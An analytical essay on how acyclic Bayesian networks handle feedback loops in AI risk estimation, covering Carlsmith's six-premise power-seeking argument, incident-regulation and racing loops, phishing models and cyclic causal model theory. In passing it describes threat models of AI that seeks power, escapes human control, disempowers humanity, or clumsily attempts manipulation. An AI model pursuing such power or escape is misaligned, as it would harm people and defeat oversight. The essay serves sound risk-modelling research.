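# Feedback loops and adaptive governance in acyclic probabilistic models of AI risk

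## Why a Bayesian network cannot contain a feedback loop

Estimates of the probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe usually break the question into parts. An analyst lists the conditions that would have to hold, gives each one a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies these probabilities. Such an estimate can be drawn as a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows in which each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it. Judea Pearl formalised these networks in the 1980s, and people have since used them for medical diagnosis, fault detection, insurance and, more recently, AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models each of its attack scenarios as a Bayesian network, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes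 using such networks to judge when AI has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous.

A Bayesian network must be acyclic, which means that no path along its arrows may lead from a variable back to itself. Yet much of what bears on AI risk involves feedback. For example, an accident leads to new rules, which change the chance of the next accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, lists as a limitation that a standard network cannot represent feedback directly without extensions. The restriction comes from the arithmetic, and a modeller who ignores it gets numbers that are not probabilities.

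### From arrows and tables to a probability

A simple example has two variables. The rules on AI developers are either strict or lax, and a serious AI incident either happens in a given year or does not. An arrow runs from the rules to the incident, which makes the rules a "parent" of the incident. The incident requires a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In this example, an incident has probability 0.2 under strict rules and 0.7 under lax ones. The rules have no parents, so they require only a single number, here a probability of 0.5 that they are strict.

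The probability of strict rules together with an incident is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Strict rules without an incident get 0.4, lax rules with an incident 0.35, and lax rules without one 0.15. The four numbers sum to 1, as they must, and together they form the joint distribution: a probability for every complete combination of values. For any number of variables the recipe is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product, over all i, of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

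This factorisation defines a Bayesian network and can greatly reduce the number of probabilities that must be specified. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations of values, but if none of them has more than three parents, their probability tables need at most 80 numbers.

In an acyclic diagram, the products always sum to 1. One can list the variables so that each comes after all its parents. The last variable on the list is not a parent of any other, so it appears only in its own table. Its probabilities sum to 1 for any values of its parents, so summing over its values removes it from the product. The variable before it is now last and can be removed the same way, and so on until only the number 1 remains. This argument fails on a cycle because every variable there is a parent of another, so none can come last.

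A well-known argument for AI catastrophe fits the acyclic form. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) reasons from six premises about the world up to 2070, each conditional on all the earlier ones: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power would serve their plans, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power (65%); (2) there are strong incentives to build them (80%); (3) it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%); (4) some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%); (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%); and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, an estimate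 that Carlsmith raised to more than 10% a year later. As a network, the argument has six variables, with arrows from each to all the later ones. The full probability tables would need 63 numbers, but the argument uses only six because its conclusion requires every premise to be true. The model is also static, meaning that each variable appears once and the network doesn't represent when things happen. Carlsmith discusses in prose how society might correct course, but the network has no arrow from a later variable to an earlier one.

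### An arrow in each direction

Now let incidents influence the rules as well. Suppose the rules are strict with probability 0.8 if there has been an incident and 0.3 if there has not. Taken alone, this second table is as reasonable as the first. Multiplying the two tables, as the recipe demands, gives:

| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
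| Lax rules | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

The sum is 0.75. A quarter of the probability has gone missing.

Dividing everything by 0.75 makes the results sum to 1, but the probability of an incident is then 0.4 under both strict and lax rules. Rules and incidents end up independent, even though the modeller specified two strong effects between them.

No joint distribution contains both tables, so a cleverer way of combining them would not help. We can see this by comparing their odds ratios. The odds of an incident are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, under strict rules and 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33, under lax rules. The odds ratio is therefore about 0.11, which is below 1, so incidents and strict rules tend not to occur together. In the other table, the odds of strict rules are 4 after an incident and about 0.43 without one. That gives an odds ratio of about 9.3, so incidents and strict rules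 tend to occur together. But a joint distribution has only one odds ratio, whichever variable we condition on, because conditioning divides the entries of each row or column by their total, which then cancels. Slavkovic and Sullivant, in *The Space of Compatible Full Conditionals is a Unimodular Toric Variety*, give the general rule that two tables without zeros can belong to the same joint distribution only if all their odds ratios agree.

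If rules and incidents each depend on the other, their two tables contain four conditional probabilities, and three of these fix the fourth if all four are to fit one joint distribution. Suppose an incident has probability 0.2 under strict rules and 0.7 under lax ones, and strict rules have probability 0.3 when there is no incident. The probability of strict rules given an incident must then be about 0.044, but for a regulator who tightens rules in response to incidents it would be above 0.3. Even with the value 0.044, for which a joint distribution exists, multiplying the tables doesn't produce that distribution, because the four products sum to about 1.13 instead of 1.

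*On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) shows that the conditional probabilities in a two-variable cycle may fit no joint distribution, exactly one, or infinitely many. If each variable copies the other, any mixture of "both true" and "both false" fits. If one variable copies the other while the other takes the opposite value, no joint distribution fits.

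Anyone can check two yes-or-no variables for a clash by hand, but larger models are harder to check. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studies conditional probabilities stored as compact formulas, as any large model must store them. A single set of four values that fails the odds test proves a clash. Ruling out clashes requires checking exponentially many such sets, and Emerson proves that the problem is intractable in general.

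Merging diagrams from different experts can create a cycle that none of them drew. If one expert draws an arrow from rules to incidents and another draws one from incidents to rules, each diagram is a valid Bayesian network, but the merged diagram is not. *Beyond DAGs* (2019) raises this problem and counts the neglect of feedback as an important limitation for models of social behaviour, where causal loops are common.

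### The missing ingredient is time

Both tables describe something real, but they contradict each other because "strict rules" is the diagram's name for two different things. It refers to the rules in force while developers are building and releasing systems in the first table, and to the rules that legislators write afterwards in the second.

In the network with a single arrow, strict rules have probability 0.5 before anyone knows whether an incident happened. Learning of an incident lowers this to 0.1 / 0.45, or about 0.22, because incidents mostly happen under lax rules. The 0.22 is an inference about whether the rules were strict when the incident happened, while the 0.8 in the other table is a forecast of whether they will be strict a year later. Both can be correct because they refer to different times.

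Giving each variable a date removes the cycle. This year's rules affect this year's incidents, which affect next year's rules, so no arrow has to point back to an earlier variable. Biologists met the same problem when they modelled genes that regulate one another, and *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018) describes a solution in which each variable stands for the activity of a gene at a specific time point. A network with a copy of every variable for each period is called a dynamic Bayesian network. To build one, a modeller needs to know the order of events. Baier and colleagues give the example of fever and Covid-19, where the disease causes fever and fever might also weaken the body's resistance to infection. If the medical studies did not record which came first, a modeller who invents an order may get spurious results.

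The ban on cycles is compatible with feedback in the world, because no dated event causes itself. A loop appears when events are grouped by type, such as "incidents" and "rules", without their dates. A static model has no dates, so it can include only one of the two arrows between incidents and rules. If it omits the arrow from incidents to rules, regulators in the model never learn from incidents, and if it omits the arrow from rules to incidents, they learn but their rules prevent nothing.

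### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies an initial change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number (including zero) of links in which more of one thing means less of the next, and balancing if that number is odd. Blood sugar regulation is a balancing loop because glucose raises insulin and insulin lowers glucose. *A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) uses this example and notes that simple Bayesian networks have great difficulty with such loops unless the process has settled into equilibrium, and AI development has not.

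Incidents and regulation form a balancing loop because more incidents bring stricter rules, which then reduce incidents. Adaptive governance closes this loop through rules and company policies that tighten or loosen in response to what is observed. After a decade with few incidents, a legislature may decide that the rules were excessive and loosen them, and incidents may then return. Harmful or alarming AI events that fall short of catastrophe but could prompt a protective response are often called warning shots. Carlsmith uses the term more narrowly, for cases where people notice and correct unintended power-seeking in comparatively weak systems. How much protection the loop gives depends on the response lag, the time between an event and when the measures it prompts take effect. Jackson and colleagues expect this lag to be long for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because the people who bear the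 risk do not control it and public opinion takes time to force a change in safety standards.

Racing between rivals is a reinforcing feedback loop. If one developer cuts safety testing to release sooner, its competitors have a reason to cut theirs, which gives the first developer a reason to cut further. Carlsmith describes the pressure as growing until each party either accepts more risk or drops out. But he points out that drug companies also compete to be first without an obvious collapse in safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces maintain a minimum standard.

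AI also speeds up AI research, because better systems help researchers build better systems. This loop is reinforcing too, but a reinforcing loop doesn't always produce accelerating growth. If each improvement makes possible a further one half as large, the total improvement levels off at twice the first step. If each makes possible a larger one, growth accelerates. Carlsmith likewise says that the assumption that such a loop explodes instead of petering out needs an argument.

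Commercial success drives two reinforcing loops. In the first, revenue attracts investment, investment pays for more capable systems, and those systems bring in more revenue. In the second, revenue can pay for lobbying. If the lobbying succeeds, the rules become less strict, compliance costs less and revenue rises again. This second loop is reinforcing because it has two negative links, from lobbying to strictness and from strictness to revenue. The strictness of the rules is also part of the loop that begins with incidents, so a company can weaken the response to a warning shot even if it had no part in the incident.

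### Observing a variable and setting it

Networks of this kind can answer two sorts of question that are easy to confuse: what to expect on learning that the rules are strict, and what would happen if somebody made them strict. The second sort concerns an intervention, which means setting a variable by outside action rather than observing its value. The modeller represents an intervention by deleting every arrow into the variable and fixing its value. Pearl's do-calculus, which Jackson and colleagues describe in their workshop paper as a framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions, can be used to determine when observations alone are enough to answer the second sort of question.

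The two answers can differ widely. Suppose half of all AI systems are dangerous and half are mild, and regulators apply strict rules to 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the mild ones. A dangerous system causes an incident with probability 0.5 under strict rules and 0.9 under lax ones. For a mild system, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. An observer who compares the two regimes finds an incident rate of 0.42 under both and might conclude that strict rules have no effect. But the rate would be 0.3 if every system were under strict rules and 0.6 if every system were under lax ones. Strict rules halve the risk, and the comparison doesn't show this because regulators applied them mostly to dangerous systems.

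Feedback often produces this kind of confusion, because rules that respond to danger appear wherever danger is. It also limits what an intervention can represent. Fixing the rules at "strict" deletes the arrow from incidents to rules, which removes the loop, so the result applies to a government that has stopped reacting to events. A government that practises adaptive governance instead chooses how strict the rules will be after an incident and how strict they will be without one. In the network, it sets the numbers in the table and keeps the arrow.

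## What published AI risk models do with feedback

Modellers who expect people to react to danger must decide how to represent that reaction in an acyclic model of AI risk. They have left out one of the arrows in the feedback loop, put the whole loop into a single probability, averaged over scenarios with different responses, or kept a static model and re-estimated it often. Some models combine several of these approaches. Each approach can give a reasonable probability of catastrophe, but each makes some questions about governance impossible to answer.

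### Leaving out an arrow

One Bayesian network puts the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people intended, at 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Five of its eleven yes-or-no variables have no parents: whether artificial general intelligence is affordable to build, whether a workable design exists, whether the AI's dangerous features are hidden from its prospective users, whether those users misunderstand the system they would put it into, and whether that system would give an AI the means to cause a catastrophe. The other six cover the AI's goals, its ability to escape human control, its power, the incentive to build and deploy it, whether anybody builds it, and whether the catastrophe occurs.

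The incentive variable accounts for a reaction to danger. If an AI would have misaligned goals and could escape control, the probability that there is an incentive to build and deploy it is 80% when these features are hidden and 1% when they are visible. Without the incentive, the probability that somebody builds the AI falls from 95% to 50%, and the probability that it then causes a catastrophe falls from 95% to 10%.

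If such an AI is feasible and would have enough power to cause a catastrophe, the tables imply a 73% chance of catastrophe when the danger is hidden and about 6% when it is visible. For the whole network in 2070, the tables' central values give a chance of about 1.6%, slightly below the published figure, which comes from sampling the inputs from ranges. The chance would be 2.9% if the danger were always hidden and 0.2% if it were always visible.

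People in this model can refuse to build AI that they can see is dangerous, but they can't learn from an accident, because nothing that happens in the model can make the danger more visible. The modeller assumed in advance that the probability of hidden features would rise to 50% by 2070. The modeller cites warning shots when explaining the numbers for five of the variables, but the network has no variable for them. Adding one, with an arrow to the visibility of the danger, would create a cycle, because visibility affects the incentive to build AI, and building AI leads to incidents.

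The modeller reran the network for each year, with inputs that follow preset trends and 10,000 samples per year. This doesn't capture learning, because each year's calculation ignores what happened in earlier years. For example, a near-disaster in 2050 has no effect on the model's results for 2051. The modeller deliberately left such effects out and suggested a dynamic Bayesian network as a later step.

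Security models have a similar problem, because attackers and defenders both adapt. Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds sketches a network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The network combines attack variables, such as the AI's command of language, with defence variables, such as email filtering, to give the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. The paper suggests that the volume of AI-enabled phishing may depend on how well current methods detect it, which would add an arrow from defence to attack. But companies that receive more phishing have a reason to buy better filters, and adding an arrow from attack to defence would create a cycle.

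Acyclic models of AI risk tend to leave out the influences on racing between AI developers. In one large map of hypotheses about AI risk, the race to build highly capable AI is an input, alongside progress in hardware and neuroscience. The race can affect later parts of the map, but an alarming event in those parts cannot ease or intensify the race. The map's underlying graph is acyclic, although some modules have double-headed arrows between them that look like loops. Those arrows are a quirk of Analytica, the modelling program used to draw the map.

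Software that builds Bayesian networks automatically needs a rule for handling loops. Meyer's thesis describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, extracting first the structure and then the probabilities. In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer proposes testing such a system on deliberately difficult texts, including circular arguments, which it should detect and report as errors. This is right for an argument that assumes its own conclusion, but the same check would also flag a sound explanation that incidents lead to rules and rules prevent incidents. Someone would then have to notice that the incidents and rules need dates, rather than delete one of the two claims.

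### Putting the loop into one number

Carlsmith discusses warning shots and corrective feedback, but his calculation has only one number for whether correction succeeds, the 40% probability he assigns to his fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power. The fourth premise already includes more than a trillion dollars of damage, so the 40% implies a 60% chance that humanity stops power-seeking AI after a warning on that scale. That figure has to cover whether governments understand what happened, how quickly they act, whether rivals cooperate and whether the measures work.

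Such a number reflects all these things if the person who chose it considered them, but other people can't see what went into it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. An interactive version of the argument, built in Analytica, lets users compare them. The reviewers' numbers imply a median probability of catastrophe of 9.15%, and a distribution fitted to their answers puts about a tenth of such experts above 17%. Two reviewers who differ on the fifth premise may disagree about how capable AI systems will be, or they may agree about that and have different opinions of governments. Evidence about past regulation would help settle only the second disagreement.

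A modeller can represent part of the response explicitly by giving it its own variable. Jackson and colleagues' list of data that could inform defence variables includes how often organisations update or retrain their defences. A variable for this frequency would distinguish a company that adapts every week from one that adapts every year. But the frequency would still be fixed, so a wave of successful attacks would not make the slower company adapt more often.

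The interactive version of Carlsmith's argument also allows for human reaction, though less directly. Its builders warn of "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to prevent a disaster they can see coming. A warning usually describes what will happen unless people act, so anyone who treats it as an unconditional forecast will be too pessimistic. They point out that the Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war despite deep conflict. Users can account for this bias by giving some weight to a general scepticism about predictions of human extinction, as well as to the six premises.

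Lowering a risk estimate because people will probably react makes sense if the estimate left that reaction out. Carlsmith's fifth premise already includes it, so a user who lowers the result for this reason may be counting the same reaction twice. It is hard to tell whether they are, because the premise combines the whole response into one number.

### Averaging over scenarios

Participants in a workshop on the interactive version encountered the feedback loop when they tried to estimate the probability of the fourth premise, about large-scale damage. They had to consider several quite different worlds. In some, people have already deployed well-behaved advanced AI and use it for defence. In others, warning shots have led to a strong response. In still others, development is slow but every system is misaligned, or a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. The probability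 of the premise is an average over all these worlds, weighted by how likely each one is.

The participants said that this made the fourth and fifth premises hard to estimate. An example with invented numbers, chosen to give Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise, shows one reason:

| World | Probability at first | Chance of trillion-dollar damage | Product | Probability once the damage has happened |
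|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AI helps with defence | 20% | 30% | 6% | 9% |
| Warning shots and a strong response | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| Slow development, all systems misaligned | 30% | 90% | 27% | 42% |
| Too fast for any response | 20% | 100% | 20% | 31% |

The products add up to 65%. The fifth premise is conditional on the damage having happened, so the weights in the last column apply. Worlds with a strong response made up 30% of the total at first but only 18% of the cases that reach the fifth premise, because the response often prevented the damage. An analyst who keeps the original weights will be too optimistic about correction. Few people do this calculation in their heads when asked for one probability.

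The workshop also discussed what would determine whether there are any warnings. If AI systems become aware of their strategic situation before they can plan well, people may notice their clumsy attempts at manipulation and treat these as warning signs, which would lower the total risk. If dangerous technical skills come first, a system with little understanding of the world might still do something catastrophic in a single step, such as releasing a biological weapon. Several participants wanted to split Carlsmith's third premise into the likelihood of building misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones. They also thought the model should show more clearly how detecting misalignment would affect decisions to deploy.

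Scenarios are easy to include in an acyclic network. The modeller makes the scenario a variable without parents and lets everything else depend on it. This preserves the differences between a world that responds and one that doesn't, and readers can substitute their own weights for the scenarios. But the weights are fixed, so events in the model can't change a weak response into a strong one, and a scenario called "strong response" usually doesn't specify which event triggered it. More detailed scenarios soon become too numerous. If the response can be strong or weak after each of five incidents, there are 32 combinations.

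### Re-estimating often

The fourth option leaves the feedback loop outside the model and relies on analysts to close it. Jackson and colleagues assume that users will update their network regularly. When a new test shows that AI systems have become better at some part of an attack, analysts enter the result and the probabilities change throughout the network. They want test results to provide a continuing feedback loop, and they add that the network's structure needs regular review as well as its numbers.

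Phishing shows how quickly a snapshot of risk can become outdated. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in automated, AI-written messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A table based only on the click rates would overstate the danger to a company with the new filters, while one based only on the detection rate would leave out what attackers do once such filters are common.

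The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that updates should happen in response to new evidence, not just on a fixed schedule. Such evidence could be the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, new evaluation results, or the failure of one of the risk model's main assumptions. They also worried that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up. Frequent updating has its own response lag, because somebody must notice the change, estimate its effects and persuade decision-makers to read the new result.

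Re-estimation keeps the model small, and it can account for reactions that nobody predicted, but only after they have happened. An estimate made today for the next five years doesn't include next year's reaction, even if the analysts expect to include it in next year's update. They also can't use the model to compare a government that would respond within six months with one that would take three years.

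Estimates are also harder to evaluate when people act on them. Under the Berkeley proposal, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, crossing a risk threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. If a network gives a 30% probability of a serious attack, the developer pauses, and no attack happens, the estimate looks like a false alarm in a record of forecasts and outcomes, even though 30% may have been a good estimate of the risk without the pause. The Berkeley paper proposes testing, among other things, whether a network correctly predicts new incidents. To apply this test fairly, analysts would have to state whether each probability assumes that people will act on it.

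### What it costs to include the loop

Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop paper that most current risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defence. In reality, a single attack can last for weeks, with each side reacting to the other, and both sides' methods change from month to month. They doubt that one representative attack can describe a whole year, let alone several.

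They consider it technically feasible to put these dynamics into the model. Modellers could give each variable a date, or add defender response functions, which specify how defences change as attacks change. They could also represent the feedback between attack and defence explicitly, or switch to agent-based models, which simulate the actions and interactions of many separate actors. The alternative is to keep the model static and rebuild it frequently.

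The objection to building the feedback loop into a model is that it requires many more numbers. Parameters can be correlated, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parameters. Giving five parameters separate values in a second period makes ten parameters, which raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But they warn that modelling such correlations can defeat its own purpose by introducing new quantities that are too uncertain. Participants at the workshop were also sceptical of very detailed models, which can look accurate while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

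This is a good reason to keep a model small, but a weaker reason to leave out the defenders' response. A simple response function needs two numbers, both uncertain, for how strongly defenders react and how long they take. A modeller who leaves the function out is still assuming that defenders don't react at all, or that they react in the same way whatever happens. A modeller who expects a strong reaction has little reason to prefer that assumption. The function can also need fewer estimates than the count of pairs suggests, because the same two numbers can apply in every period.

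The workshop's preference for using several models allows a simple check on whether feedback matters. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the possible interventions in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. If a static model and a model with feedback produce the same ranking, the loop probably doesn't matter for that decision. Agreement among five static models can't show this, since all five leave out the loop.

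### When a static estimate is right

Meyer considers the objection that Bayesian networks leave out feedback loops and institutional responses and are therefore "precise but wrong". He replies that all models simplify, and that a network at least makes its simplifications visible, so critics can point to a missing arrow. Modellers can start with the most important effects and add others later, as climate scientists did. They can also use system dynamics or agent-based models for what a network handles badly. He also says early results show that formal models outperform intuition in complex risk assessment, but this point carries little weight because the same chapter leaves empirical validation for the future.

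A stronger defence is that a probability that averages correctly over all possible responses is correct, however complicated the loops behind it are. Someone who estimates a 40% chance that correction will fail, after considering how governments and companies would react, has taken feedback into account. An estimate of this kind may be all that anyone needs to judge whether AI catastrophe is likely enough to deserve attention.

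Using a single average probability that correction fails is inadequate when the government response might change. Two analysts could both accept Carlsmith's numbers, including the 40% chance that correction fails, and both think a strong government response is as likely as a weak one. The first believes that correction fails 20% of the time after a strong response and 60% after a weak one. The second believes that governments make little difference, so the figures are 38% and 42%. Both pairs average 40%, so both analysts arrive at a 5.1% risk of catastrophe, even though they disagree about how much a strong response would reduce it.

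If a treaty raises the probability of a strong response from 50% to 80%, the first analyst's estimate of the chance that correction fails drops to 28%, and the risk of catastrophe to 3.6%. The second analyst's estimates are still almost 39% and 5.0%. The treaty removes nearly a third of the risk for the first analyst and almost none for the second, even though the published number was the same for both. In practice the treaty would probably also affect the earlier premises, for instance by making companies more careful about what they deploy, and six separate numbers don't show how these changes are related.

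### Adding time without adding feedback

Giving events dates can change an estimate even when nobody in the model reacts to anything. A modeller who had taught modelling in health economics thought that people who study AI risk spent too much effort refining probabilities and too little questioning the structure that combines them. He tested one structural assumption in Carlsmith's argument, that timing doesn't matter. Carlsmith's model gives the same estimate whether or not somebody finds a way to make AI safe before the last of the six premises comes true.

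His alternative is a race between three outcomes. The first is a catastrophe caused by AI that has escaped human control, and it requires the same steps as in Carlsmith's report. The second is alignment, which he defined as a solution that reduces the risk from out-of-control AI to zero. The third is another kind of disaster, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule. Each step has a probability and a duration. The computer runs the race thousands of times, and in each run the first outcome to occur prevents the others.

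The inputs came from his 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. Respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if AI of the relevant kind is invented, including a 9.7% chance of one caused by out-of-control AI. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how he asked the question. The median date for alignment was 2060, so judging by the medians alone, alignment would arrive slightly too late.

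The respondents disagreed widely about the dates, and about a fifth expected alignment before catastrophe. The modeller therefore drew the dates in each run at random from the survey answers. He kept each step's probability fixed at its average, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure.

The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% in the static version to 6.7% in the race, a drop of about a third. The essay in one place calls this an increase of roughly 30%, which must be a slip, since its figures and the rest of its text describe a decrease. The overall danger to humanity fell by less than a third, because much of the probability moved to runs in which a nuclear war or a totalitarian government came before an AI catastrophe.

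In the model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution. Taken literally, the model implied that each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though the modeller had little confidence that it was good enough for such a calculation. Timing made less difference when catastrophe came soon, because there was little time for anything else to happen first.

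These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that alignment happens in a single step and works perfectly. The modeller admitted that some survey questions were ambiguous, and he took people who gave no date for alignment to mean that it would never happen. In an additional run, humanity could also win the race by developing a test that shows whether an AI is aligned before anyone exposes it to dangerous situations. He thought such a test might persuade governments to ban unsafe systems. Adding the test moved a good deal more probability from catastrophe to alignment, but he presented this run only as an exploration.

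The test for unsafe AI is the closest this model comes to a government response, but the government isn't responding to anything that has gone wrong. The modeller wrote that neither his model nor Carlsmith's deals well with how governments might speed up or slow down alignment research in reaction to AI risk. He thought Carlsmith's did better, because a broad probability can cover a reaction nobody has specified, while a model with definite dates can be wrong even if it is simple and convincing.

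The model leaves out feedback, because the events in a run don't change its later dates. For example, a run with catastrophe in 2055 and alignment in 2060 ends badly, even if an accident in 2045 would have led governments to fund enough research to bring alignment forward by six years. Feedback could also make a safe run end badly. If alignment comes in 2052 and catastrophe in 2055, a race between companies set off by the invention of AI could bring catastrophe forward by five years, to before alignment. The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% comes from uncertainty about which event happens first, and feedback could lower the risk further or raise it again.

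## Mathematical theory of causal graphs with cycles

Economists and engineers have long used diagrams in which two variables cause each other. They describe each variable with an equation instead of a probability table, because probability tables around a cycle are usually inconsistent with each other. The solution to these equations represents the state in which the feedback settles. The usefulness of this approach for AI risk depends on whether the feedback settles.

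### Two equations that depend on each other

The simplest case has two variables:

X = aY + e₁

Y = bX + e₂

Here a is the change in X when Y rises by one, and b is the change in Y when X rises by one. The shocks e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects X and Y. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for X gives

X = (e₁ + ae₂) / (1 − ab).

The loop therefore multiplies a shock to X by 1/(1 − ab). The product ab is negative for a balancing loop and positive for a reinforcing one.

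As an example of a balancing loop, let X be the number of AI incidents above the usual level and Y the strictness of the rules. Suppose each extra incident raises strictness by one unit (b = 1) and each unit of strictness prevents half an incident (a = −0.5). A shock of 10 incidents raises strictness by 10 units, which prevents 5 incidents. Regulators then relax the rules by 5 units, which lets 2.5 incidents return, and so on. The sum 10 − 5 + 2.5 − 1.25 + … comes to about 6.7, so the loop removes a third of the shock.

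For a reinforcing loop, let X and Y be the weeks of safety testing that two rival developers cut. If one matches its rival's cuts in full and the other matches half, ab is 0.5, and an initial cut of 10 weeks grows to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. When a reinforcing loop is strong, a small error in ab changes the estimate greatly. The multiplier is 10 when ab is 0.9 and 20 when ab is 0.95, and a survey of experts could not measure ab precisely enough to distinguish the two values.

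These sums converge only if ab lies between −1 and 1. With ab = 2, the formula wrongly turns a 10-week cut into 10 weeks of extra testing. The successive cuts would actually be 10, 20 and 40 weeks, and keep growing. With ab = −2, the result depends on how people adjust. If each side corrects fully in turn, every correction overshoots by more than the last. If both adjust gradually and continuously, they reach the formula's solution, which is a third of the shock.

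The equations of a cyclic causal model don't by themselves determine whether the system settles. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) distinguishes two ways to read them, as rules for repeated updating or as descriptions of the state in which a continuous process stops changing. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (2021) points out that the same equations can describe a stable or an unstable equilibrium.

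The equations avoid the clash between tables because a and b are responses, which can differ from what an observer would see. In the balancing example, suppose the two shocks are independent and equally variable. An analyst who plots incidents against strictness will find 0.25 more incidents for each extra unit of strictness, even though each unit prevents half an incident. In this framework, fixing the rules means deleting the equation for Y, and a shock of 10 incidents then has its full effect.

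### Equations with no solution, or with many

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to equations of any form. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of other variables and random shocks. Without cycles, one can calculate the variables in order, so there is always exactly one solution. With cycles, there may be many solutions, as when X = Y and Y = X, or none, as when X = Y + 1 and Y = X.

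Even a model with exactly one solution can lose it when somebody intervenes. An earlier version of the work, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, gives an example with three equations:

x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

In this example, x₁ and x₂ could be the speeds of two AI developers who match each other exactly, and x₃ the influence of a regulator who holds one of them back when the other speeds up. While the regulator reacts, the system has an equilibrium in which x₁ = e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If somebody fixes x₃ at 1, the regulator no longer reacts, and an equilibrium exists only if e₁ + e₂ is exactly −1, which almost never happens with random shocks.

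Bongers, Forré and colleagues call a model "simple" if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution for its own variables, given the values of the others. A simple model determines a unique joint distribution, and still does after any intervention. All acyclic models are simple. The two linear equations form a simple model whenever ab isn't 1. This includes ab = 2, where the process diverges from the solution, so a modeller also has to check that the process is stable.

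### Reading independence off the graph

The arrows of a Bayesian network also show which variables carry no information about each other once certain others are known. These independences keep the network's probability tables small. Under the usual rule, d-separation, two variables are independent given the known variables if every path between them is blocked. Knowing an intermediate variable or a common cause on a path blocks it. A common effect blocks the path unless the effect or one of its descendants is known.

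Spirtes (1995), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, proved that this rule still works for linear equations with cycles and independent shocks, but found a counterexample among non-linear ones. X and Y are independent random numbers, and Z and W form a loop:

Z = WY + a shock

W = ZX + a shock

Let X and Y be the strengths of the loop's two links, so that XY takes the place of ab above. X and Y remain dependent once Z and W are known, because the joint probability density contains a term in 1 − XY, which cannot be split into one factor for X and another for Y. By the rule, they should be independent, since every path between them runs through Z and W.

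Spirtes replaces the loop with an acyclic group and treats anything that influences one member as influencing them all. In a model where incidents and rules form a loop, lobbying acts on rules and software defects act on incidents. The replacement makes lobbying and software defects each a parent of both incidents and rules. Independencies read from the new graph are valid again, but the graph shows fewer of them and needs larger conditional probability tables.

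Most AI risk networks use yes-or-no variables. Pearl and Dechter published a proof that the d-separation rule holds for such discrete variables whenever the equations have a unique solution. Neal's *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback* (2011) gives a counterexample. Its equations have a unique solution, but if one updates the variables in turn, two of them can flip back and forth forever. Bongers, Forré and colleagues repaired the theorem by also requiring unique solutions for certain parts of the model. Neal thought that having to check such extra conditions made cyclic networks less attractive.

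### Chain graphs and dependency networks

Some methods use probabilities instead of equations. A chain graph uses plain lines to join variables that influence each other, and arrows only between the resulting groups. Lauritzen and Richardson proposed reading each group as the equilibrium of a feedback process. In *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding*, Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2026) develop this idea with Gibbs sampling, in which the variables take turns and each draws a new value at random from its distribution given the current values of its neighbours and parents. To model an intervention, one holds a variable fixed while the others continue to take turns.

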